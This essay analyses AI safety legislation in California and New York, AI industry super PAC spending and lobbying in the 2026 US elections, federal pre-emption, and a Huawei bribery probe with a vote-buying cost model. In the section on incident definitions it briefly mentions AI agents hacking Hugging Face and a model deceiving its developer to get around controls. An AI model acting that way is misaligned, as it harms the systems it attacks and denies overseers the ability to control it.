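The experts' influence is clearest in the choice of transparency over direct controls, and in the third-party assessments that were later dropped from the bill. Newsom had rejected SB 1047's stronger duties when he vetoed it, and Wiener left its release ban, shutdown requirement and liability provisions out of SB 53. According to a California State Senate press release, SB 53 also turned voluntary commitments by companies such as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law.

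Industry also directly influenced the bill's text. San Francisco Public Press reported that Wiener softened the bill after lobbyists complained of too many constraints. According to *SB 53, the landmark AI transparency bill, is now law in California*, Anthropic endorsed it after weeks of negotiation over its wording, while OpenAI lobbied against such legislation. Anthropic's support shows that at least one developer found the law tolerable, but it doesn't show whether the law is strict enough.

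Nobody has publicly said who asked for the third-party assessments to be removed. Wiener's communications director said the late changes came from discussions among the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line*. Four days after the final vote, Wiener told the newspaper that he couldn't recall many of the details. When it asked his staff who had made individual edits, they replied that they were "unable to answer these questions". If Wiener, who knew the bill best, couldn't account for its last changes, most of his colleagues probably couldn't either, though forgetting a line edit from the hectic end of a session isn't evidence of capture.

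### New York's RAISE Act

When Bores introduced the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, he wanted AI developers to have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major incidents. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) reports that legislators dropped the third-party review and the whistleblower rules before they passed the bill in June 2025. Bores's office thought that existing labour law already covered most of the whistleblower section.

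The bill that passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), was still stricter than SB 53. It prohibited developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. SB 1047 would have capped fines at 10% and 30% of a model's training cost. Those caps would have equaled New York's for a model that cost $100 million to train, the cheapest that SB 1047 covered, and would have been ten times as high for one that cost $1 billion.

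In New York, a governor can agree to sign a bill if legislators promise to amend it afterwards. Governor Kathy Hochul's opening offer in December was to replace the whole RAISE Act with text copied almost word for word from California's SB 53. An anonymous source told Lapowsky, in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, that signing this version would differ little from vetoing the bill, since large developers already had to obey SB 53 in California. That is a little too harsh, because New York's attorney general would have gained the power to punish developers as well.

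Before Hochul signed the bill on 19 December, the sponsors regained some of what they had lost. The agreed changes replaced the entire text, though she described them as "certain clarifications" in a memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). She signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and its text appears in a bill from the New York State Senate (2026).

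| Subject | Passed in June 2025 | In effect from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Large developers | Over $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Small models trained to imitate large ones | Covered if the computing cost over $5 million | No special provision |
| Release | Forbidden if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Allowed, with a summary of risk assessments |
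| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, but for a narrower range of incidents |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Oversight | Attorney general and the homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services, with the attorney general suing for the main penalties |

The 72-hour deadline and the new office were the sponsors' main gains over SB 53. The office can require companies to report or publish more than the law lists, and the large developers must pay its costs. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) adds that the sponsors changed some of the wording. A New York safety plan must describe "in detail" how a company "handles" each risk, while a California plan need only describe how the company "approaches" it. The difference could matter if the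 attorney general sues a company over a vague plan.

### Lobbying one governor

The New York case fits Madison's belief that a larger body is harder to corrupt, although nobody has shown any corruption. Industry groups including NetChoice and the American Innovators Network lobbied the legislature without success, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). They then turned to Governor Hochul, which meant persuading one person rather than a legislature of 213, and her rewrite removed key provisions that the industry had opposed.

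On the other side, Bores held a fundraiser that collected $250,000 for Hochul's campaign. A super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections) with AI industry backing attacked him in an advertisement. One of Lapowsky's sources had a "gut reaction" that the super PAC had scared the governor. Hochul's spokeswoman denied that donations affected her decisions.

There are more innocent explanations for the rewrite. Companies find one set of rules easier to follow than two, and IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* quotes Hochul presenting the law as a "unified benchmark" for the leading technology states. President Trump was also preparing an executive order against state AI laws, and two large states with similar rules might be harder to challenge. According to Lapowsky's sources, Hochul's proposal went further than the local industry group Tech:NYC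 had asked for, which suggests she wasn't simply doing what lobbyists wanted, unless other lobbyists wanted more. After the signing, Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment with California.

The legislatures made some of the concessions themselves. California's weakened SB 1047 before it reached Newsom, and New York's removed the audits from the RAISE Act. But both legislatures passed bans on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, and in each state the governor stopped the ban.

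### What one informed legislator can do

Supporters of AI regulation often argue that having even one legislator who understands the subject makes a large difference, because that legislator can introduce a bill. Wiener and Bores are their best examples. Most of their colleagues only had to be willing to support someone who understood how developers train a frontier model. Bores has a master's degree in computer science, and Wiener brought back a substantial bill within a year of losing the first one.

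If this is right, educating a small body takes even fewer resources than the British figures suggest, because a campaign could concentrate on a few likely sponsors and the staff who draft and negotiate their bills. How much this would achieve depends on the legislature's rules. Individual members of the majority party can often get a bill passed in American states, whereas ControlAI persuaded 125 British lawmakers and still needed the support of the government, which refused to back its proposed ban.

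An informed sponsor also depends on other people's knowledge. The California Legislature (2025) lists three advocacy groups as the source of SB 53: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. The first two had also sponsored SB 1047, Encode under its earlier name of Encode Justice. Anthropic gave Wiener's office technical help. They all had expertise that a state senator's staff would struggle to match, but they also all wanted something from the law. A sponsor's advisers can influence the whole chamber without meeting any of its other members.

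The main objection to this argument is that colleagues who follow a sponsor add votes but no independent judgement, so they repeat the sponsor's mistakes. The final Senate vote on SB 53 was 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), in a chamber of 30 Democrats and ten Republicans. Many senators may therefore have been following their party, which would make the vote a poor guide to what they had learned. An earlier, narrower version had passed the Senate by 37 to 0, according to the same Assembly committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Party loyalty explains less of the support for the RAISE Act, which came from both parties.

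Wiener's bills received independent scrutiny, but much of it happened before or after the floor votes. The working group studied the subject separately, committee staff compared SB 53 with its predecessor, and Newsom made his own decision to veto SB 1047. Supporters of SB 1047 think the veto was wrong, but it led to a second expert opinion, which a chamber that trusted Wiener completely would not have requested.

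Relying on one expert also leaves a legislature exposed when that person moves on. Wiener and Bores both ran for Congress in 2026.

### How good the laws are

Supporters consider disclosure a sensible first step because nobody yet knows which controls best prevent a catastrophe. A law that prescribed controls might fix the wrong ones in place, while published plans and incident reports would give legislators better evidence for the next law. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's main definitions every year. Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Gounardes told City & State that New York had passed "the strongest law in the country", and Bores said it proved that SB 53 was only a first step.

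Critics who wanted stricter rules point out that the laws let a company release a model that fails its own safety tests, provided that the release doesn't break the company's plan and the company reports the results honestly. They argue that the revenue threshold makes this worse, because a model's danger doesn't depend on how much its developer earned last year. They also note that the largest fine for a first violation is only 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that could be fined.

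Other critics thought the original RAISE Act was too strong. The Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that it let the attorney general decide what counted as an unreasonable risk, leaving legislators and their constituents with little say. This is a fair concern about any broad standard, though courts would have made the final decision. The final law has no such standard. It still gives an appointed office some power to write rules, but only on reporting and transparency.

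The definition of an incident may be the laws' most serious technical weakness. Theft of a model or loss of control over it counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone or leads to a catastrophe. The only kind of incident that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, and it counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The AI agents that hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 are not known to have injured anyone, so a developer could argue that it didn't have to report a similar attack. The legislators' drafts that these laws replaced, SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act, handled this better because they would have covered a model that acted without a user's request, as long as the incident clearly showed an increased risk of critical harm.

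Both states acted faster than Congress. California took just under two years from the introduction of SB 1047 to the date SB 53 took effect. New York would have been quicker without Hochul's compromise amendments, which delayed the RAISE Act by more than nine months. The original act was due to take effect in March 2026, 90 days after she signed it.

Illinois has passed an audit law, and California's legislators took up independent assessment again in September 2026 with two bills, SB 813 and AB 1405. The working group's recommendation on third-party checks may therefore influence later laws more than it did SB 53.

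There is little public evidence yet of how well companies comply. Anyone can read the safety plans that large developers publish in California, apart from redactions for trade secrets or security, but incident reports and internal risk assessments are exempt from the state's public records law. Starting in January 2027, California must produce annual summaries of the incident reports that don't name the companies. New York's first report is due a year later.

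## Campaign money and lobbying: the 2026 US elections

When Alex Bores and Scott Wiener ran for Congress in 2026, AI investors and executives were spending tens of millions of dollars to influence congressional races. Most of the money went through two networks of super PACs, one favoring light regulation and the other stricter rules. Super PACs can't give to candidates or coordinate with them.

### Two rival networks

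The super PAC network Leading the Future launched in August 2025. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors. The network wants a single set of national AI rules that would override state laws.

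Public First formed a few months later to oppose it. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, lead the group. Jenkins (2026), in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, put Anthropic's contributions at $40 million and reported another $1 million from its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

The two networks disagree less than their spending suggests. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reports that both support some safeguards, such as protecting children online. Leading the Future supports the final RAISE Act, and opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for a stricter version. Public First has fought attempts to override state laws, but Carson told CNBC that he would accept overriding them as part of a comprehensive federal law.

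Both groups of donors also have money at stake. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, which would save money under lighter rules. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, and a law requiring what Anthropic already does would cost it less than it would cost a less careful rival. Legislators who hear from Amodei or Andreessen are therefore hearing from someone with a financial interest, even though Amodei may sincerely fear the technology and Andreessen may sincerely believe that regulation would delay its benefits.

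### From donor to advertisement

A super PAC must publish its donors' names, but a nonprofit usually doesn't have to. Public First Action, the nonprofit that runs Public First's PACs, keeps its donors private, but Anthropic has announced its gifts to the group. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that the super PAC Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog alleges this breaks federal disclosure rules.

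*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic prohibited Public First from spending money from Anthropic on elections. This restriction probably matters less than it appears to, because the group can use Anthropic's money to pay for public education and save more of its other donors' money for campaigns.

Each network divides its election money between a Republican arm and a Democratic one. Leading the Future's arms are called American Mission and Think Big, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Public First's Jobs and Democracy PAC supported Bores, a Democrat. Separate arms let a network support candidates of both parties without asking Republican voters to trust a group that also helps Democrats.

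By August 2026 the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, had collected over 175 advertisements by AI-funded super PACs in federal and state races. Jenkins reports that most of them did not discuss AI. Voters can therefore help elect a candidate without learning that AI donors backed the candidate because of the candidate's views on AI. A member who wins this way has no instructions from voters about AI, which makes it hard to act as a delegate on the subject.

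### Threatening members who are never targeted

The AI networks copied Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry funded heavily in 2024. Fairshake raised a very large sum, spent it against candidates who favoured strict rules, and rewarded allies in both parties. Congress later passed a law the industry wanted on stablecoins, a type of cryptocurrency.

Leading the Future announced early that it had commitments of $140 million. If it spent $8 million against each opponent, it could afford to attack about 17 people, or 3% of Congress. But a member deciding whether to sponsor an AI bill doesn't know who those 17 will be, and has good reason to think sponsors are the most likely targets. The network needs to carry out the threat only once or twice for all 535 members to notice.

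Madison thought size protected an assembly because plotters must trust one another. A threat needs no recruits or secrecy, so size protects an assembly much less against one. State AI laws also depended on one or two informed sponsors, so the network might be able to prevent a bill in Congress by deterring only a few such people.

In *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026), Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, said that politicians who push for AI regulation without the industry's input learn that Leading the Future will target them. Those who lead the push, however, can count on support from Public First. Advocates of regulation can also frighten incumbents. A third group, Guardrails Alliance, which also favours strict rules, spent over $1 million against Democratic congressman Jimmy Gomez, who lost.

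Nobody has measured how many bills the threat prevented, since members who decide against writing a bill rarely say so. It clearly did not stop Congress from writing them. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) cites a count of at least 99 AI-related bills in the current Congress, about half of them meant to reduce harms. The threat may still have weakened some of them.

### The New York primary

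Bores was the first major target. He ran for a safe Democratic seat in Manhattan, so the June 2026 primary would effectively choose the next member. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. A Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit reports that Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Jenkins reports $13 million from Public First's Jobs and Democracy PAC and nearly $19 million from three pro-regulation PACs together. By any of these counts, more AI money was spent for Bores than against him.

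He came second to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, who won 39% of the vote. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and promised to pursue much the same policy on AI, so the result was less of a victory for Leading the Future than it looked. In his victory speech, Lasher told the AI companies that he wouldn't be taking his cues "from either of you".

It is also unclear whether the $8 million changed the result. Observers expected Lasher to win, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg backed him with $10 million. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which campaigned for the California law, told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*) that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. But Calvin supported Bores, and at least $13 million of pro-Bores advertising accompanied the backlash and could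 explain much of his rise.

The attack did hurt Leading the Future's fundraising. Brockman had already given it $25 million that year, but he withdrew a planned gift of the same size after OpenAI employees protested about the Bores race. In October Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the network had named, said through a spokesperson that he wouldn't donate again.

### The November results

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. The table gives the networks' results as NDTV Profit reported them that week, when two of Leading the Future's races were still uncalled. Public First supplied its own spending total.

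| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in the midterms | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates elected | 41 | 10 |
| Share elected | 85% | 59% |
| Spending on the Bores primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

These totals add up to $117 million, but Stan reports $79 million from all AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats. The lower figure comes from Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White. The networks' own figures may include spending that the tracker leaves out, such as money for state races or advertising by nonprofits.

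Leading the Future's most expensive general-election defeat was in South Carolina. American Mission and Building the Future, a new super PAC closely linked to the network, spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham. Donald Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024, yet Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

Wiener won his California seat after Public First transferred $3 million to a committee supporting him. Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law, defeated a Republican incumbent whom Public First had spent $600,000 opposing. A super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen had also spent $977,000 helping Rutinel in his primary. Congress will therefore have at least two new members who have written AI legislation.

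### Why win rates mislead

If a super PAC supports 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and eight who each have a 40% chance, about 41 of the 48 should win even if its money changes nothing. These percentages are invented, but Leading the Future had the same result.

The network did favour likely winners in the general election. Stan reports that it spent about $10 million on those races, mostly in safe seats. Sledge compared federal records with independent race ratings and found that, by late October, AI super PACs had made only 5% of their direct expenditures in contested general election races.

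*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) looked separately at competitive races, which forecasters rated as toss-ups or only leaning towards one party. By the morning after the election, news organizations had called 12 competitive races in which AI or crypto super PACs had spent money. The side those PACs backed had lost nine of them. Across the 12 races, the PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side.

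That count exaggerates the AI industry's losses because it includes the crypto industry's. Crypto groups spent over $64 million on one Senate race in Ohio and lost it. According to White's descriptions of the nine defeats, AI groups spent a total of about $7 million across six of those races. Almost $1 million of that came from Public First, which had helped a Republican win his primary in Alabama before he lost in November.

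The national swing to the Democrats also explains many of the defeats. In Fortune's tally of the closest races, which Stan cites, most Republicans backed by AI money from either side lost. Plenty of Republicans without AI money lost too. Public First's Carson called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but the group can't fairly describe Leading the Future's defeats as a rejection of the industry while blaming the swing for its own.

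Spending in safe seats can still affect who holds them. A district that always elects Democrats chooses its member in the Democratic primary, where fewer people vote and candidates are often less well known. Sledge found that the networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, mostly on uncertain ones. Public First spent more than $1.6 million helping Valerie Foushee of North Carolina win hers. As co-chair of the House Democrats' AI commission, Foushee is one of the people in charge of educating her party about AI law, and a group with a particular view of that law helped keep her in office. If Leading the Future had done the same, advocates of regulation would probably have called it an attempt at capture.

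Money also doesn't guarantee that a winner will agree with the donor. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the race for governor of Florida, and he came out in favour of state AI rules that the network's funders oppose. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who received nearly $600,000 in support, broadly shares the network's position, but he may have held it before he received the support. Donors look for candidates who already agree with them, so agreement afterwards is weak evidence of influence.

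### What voters told the exit pollsters

In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* adds that 56% called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. In an NBC News poll in March, 57% of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. The questions differed, so the rise from 57% to two-thirds is only approximate.

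The 56% figure probably overstates how much voters cared about advanced AI. Many were angry about data centres, which they associated with higher electricity bills. People also tend to say an issue matters when a pollster names it. Earlier in the year, Blue Rose Research asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues. AI ranked 29th, although its importance had risen more than that of any other issue.

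Members of Congress will still see the exit poll. Alex Jacquez, of the progressive group Groundwork Collective, told Bloomberg that they would be "much more frightened of being on the wrong side of voters" than of AI money. He wants that to be true, but the candidates' behaviour gives his claim some support. In Utah, the Republican state legislator Doug Fiefia attacked AI super PACs in his campaign for the state senate and won his primary against a sitting senator with 69.5% of the vote. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

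Members who follow the exit poll will learn what voters fear, but little about which rules would help. A two-thirds majority that expects harm from AI could support anything from a limit on data centres to a ban on superintelligence.

### Lobbying between elections

Companies can lobby legislators all year, while elections come only every two years. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, according to POGO, a watchdog that reviewed their disclosures. That was 61% more than in the same months of 2025.

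The exact total is uncertain. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) gives $2.15 million for Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI, which add up to $5.79 million rather than the $7.5 million in the title. Infobae attributes the gap to the companies' different accounting methods. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, the most of any large technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

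POGO's total comes to about $14,000 per member of Congress over three months, though part of it paid for contact with the White House and federal agencies. ControlAI's British briefings probably cost about £2,200 per lawmaker in total. The companies can therefore afford to contact members repeatedly, and with a combined market value of trillions of dollars, they could spend far more.

Public First reported spending more on the elections than Leading the Future, and Anthropic, which supports some regulation, spent more on lobbying than OpenAI. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", which is wrong about the elections and doubtful about lobbying. The companies also asked for different things. OpenAI discussed oversight of its most advanced models and legal protection for sharing safety information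 with competitors, while Anthropic's long list included export controls and who pays for data centres' electricity.

### Whether donors get meetings

Meetings help lobbyists only if someone important attends. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman (2016) tested whether donations make such a person more likely to attend. A political organization asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, who lived in the district and had donated to campaigns. It told a random group of offices that the visitors were donors and described them to the rest only as constituents.

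Senior officials were three to four times as likely to make themselves available when they knew the visitors were donors. Among offices that didn't know, only 2.4% offered the member of Congress or the chief of staff, according to Election Law Blog. All the visitors were donors, and the organization chose at random which offices to tell, so telling them probably caused the difference. But 2.4% of fewer than 191 offices is at most four, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

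The visitors were not famous or especially rich, and none of them mentioned a gift to a super PAC. Kalla and Broockman infer that large donors would get meetings even more easily. That is plausible, but they didn't test it or examine whether the meetings changed anyone's vote.

*Do political donors have greater access to government officials?* (Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez) found no evidence that donors had better access to local governments in five US states, measured by how the governments handled requests for public records. Officials must answer such requests by law, whereas a congressman can refuse a meeting for any reason, so the two results are compatible. The comparison suggests that fixed rules about whom officials must answer could reduce donors' advantage.

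Lobbying clients also pay for personal connections. *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that when a US senator left office, the revenue generated by lobbyists who had once worked for that senator fell by 24%. The drop was immediate and lasting, and it was larger if the senator had been senior. LSE's *Putting a price on the value of Washington political connections* gives the average loss as $177,000.

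The lobbyists knew as much about policy the day after the senator left as the day before, so their clients must have been paying partly for access to that senator. The lobbyists kept about three-quarters of their revenue, though, so most of it came from expertise or other contacts. The study doesn't show that the access changed laws, and clients may have overestimated its value.

The larger fall for senior senators matters for any plan to concentrate AI policy in one committee, because the chair's former staff would suddenly become very valuable to AI companies and to Public First.

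### Federal pre-emption as a test

Under federal pre-emption, a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. Much of the technology industry wants this for AI, so it is a good test of what the industry's influence has achieved.

In 2025 Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to a large budget bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The vote came a month before Leading the Future launched, so the result can't be attributed to either super PAC network. A lopsided vote can also hide a closer disagreement, because members often join the winning side once they know the outcome.

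*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republicans were promoting similar language again by November. When Congress still didn't pass it, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. The privacy group EPIC argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

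The administration still affected state laws without a vote in Congress. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's AI safety bill, which was similar to California's SB 53. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) notes that the bill passed a House committee without dissent before dying in the state senate. In May Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI. Both states' retreats fit the idea that a threat can work before anyone carries it out, though neither proves that federal pressure was the cause.

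Industry thus made more progress with one president than with 100 senators, much as it had with New York's governor. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million over the election cycle, mainly to Republicans. But many Republicans opposed state AI laws on principle. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, told CNBC that these laws were "hurting innovation". We can't tell from the donations whether they persuaded the administration or merely supported people who already agreed.

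The industry also has a serious argument for pre-emption. Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association, complains that states write incompatible rules, for example requiring companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they need to do it. His association estimated that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure depends on the association's own assumptions about how fast companies would adopt AI.

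Congress moved towards a compromise in 2026. A bipartisan House draft in June proposed overriding state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). That month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year freeze. The narrower FRONTIER Act followed in July. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning risk transparency, audits and incident reports, the main subjects of the California and New York laws.

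Trahan's rewrite would instead leave stricter state laws in force, and Lau and colleagues report that she may go ahead without her Republican co-author. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate on 1 December at which Schruers still wanted one national standard. Fiefia, who plans to reintroduce his Utah bill, opposed a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

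By early December 2026, the industry had an executive order and some weaker state laws, but no federal statute overriding state laws. Public First and its allies had preserved most state laws but had no federal safety law either. The stalemate suits Leading the Future better, since companies without new federal duties can carry on as before. The network may not have caused it, though, because most bills fail in Congress whether or not anyone spends money against them.

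Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, reminded its opponents after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". The industry can therefore block a bill with the support of 41 senators from either party, though the same rule makes it hard for the industry to pass a pre-emption law. The network plans to keep spending in the 2028 campaign.

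## Bribery and the size of the body: the Huawei investigation in the European Parliament

Helping a legislator win an election is legal in the United States if the donor follows the rules, but paying a legislator for a vote is bribery. Both sides of a bribe have reason to hide it, so most of the evidence comes from criminal investigations, which take years and may end without a conviction. In March 2025, Belgian prosecutors made public an investigation into alleged bribery in the European Parliament for the benefit of Huawei, a Chinese technology company. The Parliament has 720 members, which is near the upper limit for a small body, so the case also bears on whether larger size protects against bribery.

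### What the prosecutors allege

On 13 March 2025, about 100 police officers carried out 21 searches in Belgium and Portugal. Prosecutors alleged that a criminal organization had engaged in corruption at the Parliament since 2021 "under the guise of commercial lobbying". Engadget's *Huawei allegedly 'benefited' from European Parliament bribery scheme* lists the forms they said it took, including payment for political positions, travel expenses and regular invitations to football matches. According to TRT World's *Fresh corruption scandal rocks EU parliament, several arrested*, prosecutors also said the organization disguised kickbacks as conference expenses and paid them through intermediaries.

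Huawei replied that it has a "zero-tolerance policy" towards corruption and is committed to obeying the law. The day after the raids, the Parliament banned the company's lobbyists from its premises (AP News, *Huawei lobbyists banned from accessing European Parliament after bribery arrests*, 2025).

Prosecutors soon charged four people with active corruption (offering or paying bribes) and belonging to a criminal organization, and a fifth with money laundering (De Ruiter, 2025, *Five people charged in European Parliament corruption probe linked to suspected bribery*). They had charged three more people by the end of March, bringing the total to eight (Malay Mail, 2025). None of the people police detained on the first day was a member of the European Parliament (MEP), though investigators were reportedly looking at about 15 current and former MEPs.

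In their first statements, prosecutors referred only to "political decisions" and did not say which ones. Huawei's disputes with European governments have mostly been about telecoms equipment, so the case is useful for comparison but is not an example of bribery over AI law.

### The vote on immunity

MEPs have legal immunity, and Belgian investigators can't compel them to testify unless the Parliament agrees. Within weeks of the raids, prosecutors asked it to lift the immunity of five members. They withdrew the request for the Italian MEP Giusi Princi a few hours later, after realizing that she had not yet been elected when the alleged events took place. Antena 3's *Un europarlamentar a fost confundat cu un om de afaceri*, which draws on reporting by Politico, describes a second mistake. Prosecutors had accused the Maltese MEP Daniel Attard of receiving suspicious money from China and Hong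 Kong, but in March 2026 they acknowledged that the bank account belonged to a businessman with the same name.

*EU Parliament shields MEPs from Huawei corruption probe* (Stan, 2026) reported on 4 June that the Parliament had voted to protect all four remaining members. That was probably a vote in its legal affairs committee, because on 16 June the Parliament voted 344 to 234 to lift the immunity of one of them, the Italian MEP Fulvio Martusciello (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU strips immunity from Italian MEP in Huawei bribery probe*). *Huawei-gate* (Τελόπουλος, 2026) reported on 22 June that the other three had kept theirs. Lifting immunity allows an investigation to proceed and is not a finding of guilt. The case was still under investigation in late June 2026, so prosecutors' claims about bribes remain allegations.

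The prosecutors' mistakes gave MEPs a legitimate reason for caution, since immunity exists partly to protect elected members from unfounded cases. But MEPs were also deciding whether the police could question their own colleagues. If a body can block investigations of its members, taking a bribe is less risky for them, whatever the body's reasons for blocking an investigation.

Even if all 15 members under scrutiny had taken bribes, they would be about 2% of the Parliament, where a majority is 361. But a briber may not need a majority, and the size of the chamber offers little protection against a few paid members who write to officials, propose amendments and persuade colleagues unaware of the payments. If legislators follow their best-informed colleagues, as Zelizer found in the United States, one trusted specialist might be more useful to a briber than 50 ordinary members.

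### The price of a majority

Size should matter more when a briber has to buy the vote itself. Suppose that every member sells a vote for the same price *c*, that nobody would support the briber for free, and that nobody bids against the briber. In a body with an odd number of members *n*, a majority costs

$$\frac{n+1}{2}\,c$$

If each vote costs *c*, bribing a bare majority costs 5*c* in a body of nine and 218*c* in a body of 435, the size of the US House of Representatives. At $100,000 a vote, that would be $500,000 for the first and $21.8 million for the second.

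The larger body is also more likely to expose the plot, as Madison argued about cabals. If each member approached has an independent 5% chance of reporting the offer, a briber who approaches five people has a 77% chance of keeping the plot secret. For a briber who approaches 218, the chance is about 1 in 72,000.

Each of the nine would probably demand a larger bribe than a House member, because each has more influence over the decision and may face more scrutiny from journalists. But the bribe would have to be about 44 times as large for a majority of the nine to cost as much as a majority of the House.

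A large body is much cheaper to bribe when it is closely divided, because the briber needs fewer additional votes. If 200 of the 435 members already support the bill, the briber needs only 18 more, which reduces the cost from $21.8 million to $1.8 million.

### When a rival can bid afterwards

The larger body loses nearly all of its advantage if someone else is willing to pay for the opposite result. *Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) models two vote buyers who move in turn, with the losing side always getting a last chance to break up the winner's coalition. It shows that buying a supermajority can then be cheaper than buying a bare majority.

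In a simple version, members don't care about the bill and vote for whoever pays them more. The first buyer wants the bill to pass and gives *b* to each of *k* members. A rival with a budget *W* then tries to defeat it, which takes (*n* + 1)/2 votes. The *n* − *k* members who received nothing will join the rival for almost nothing, so the number of paid members the rival must win over is

$$\frac{n+1}{2}-(n-k)=k-\frac{n-1}{2}$$

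The rival has to pay each of them at least *b*. The first buyer is safe if this would use up the rival's whole budget, so the smallest sufficient bribe and the total cost are

$$b=\frac{W}{k-\frac{n-1}{2}},\qquad kb=\frac{kW}{k-\frac{n-1}{2}}$$

The table applies these formulas to a body of nine.

| Members bribed | Paid members the rival must win over | Bribe for each member | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
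| 5 | 1 | *W* | 5*W* |
| 6 | 2 | *W*/2 | 3*W* |
| 7 | 3 | *W*/3 | 2.3*W* |
| 8 | 4 | *W*/4 | 2*W* |
| 9 | 5 | *W*/5 | 1.8*W* |

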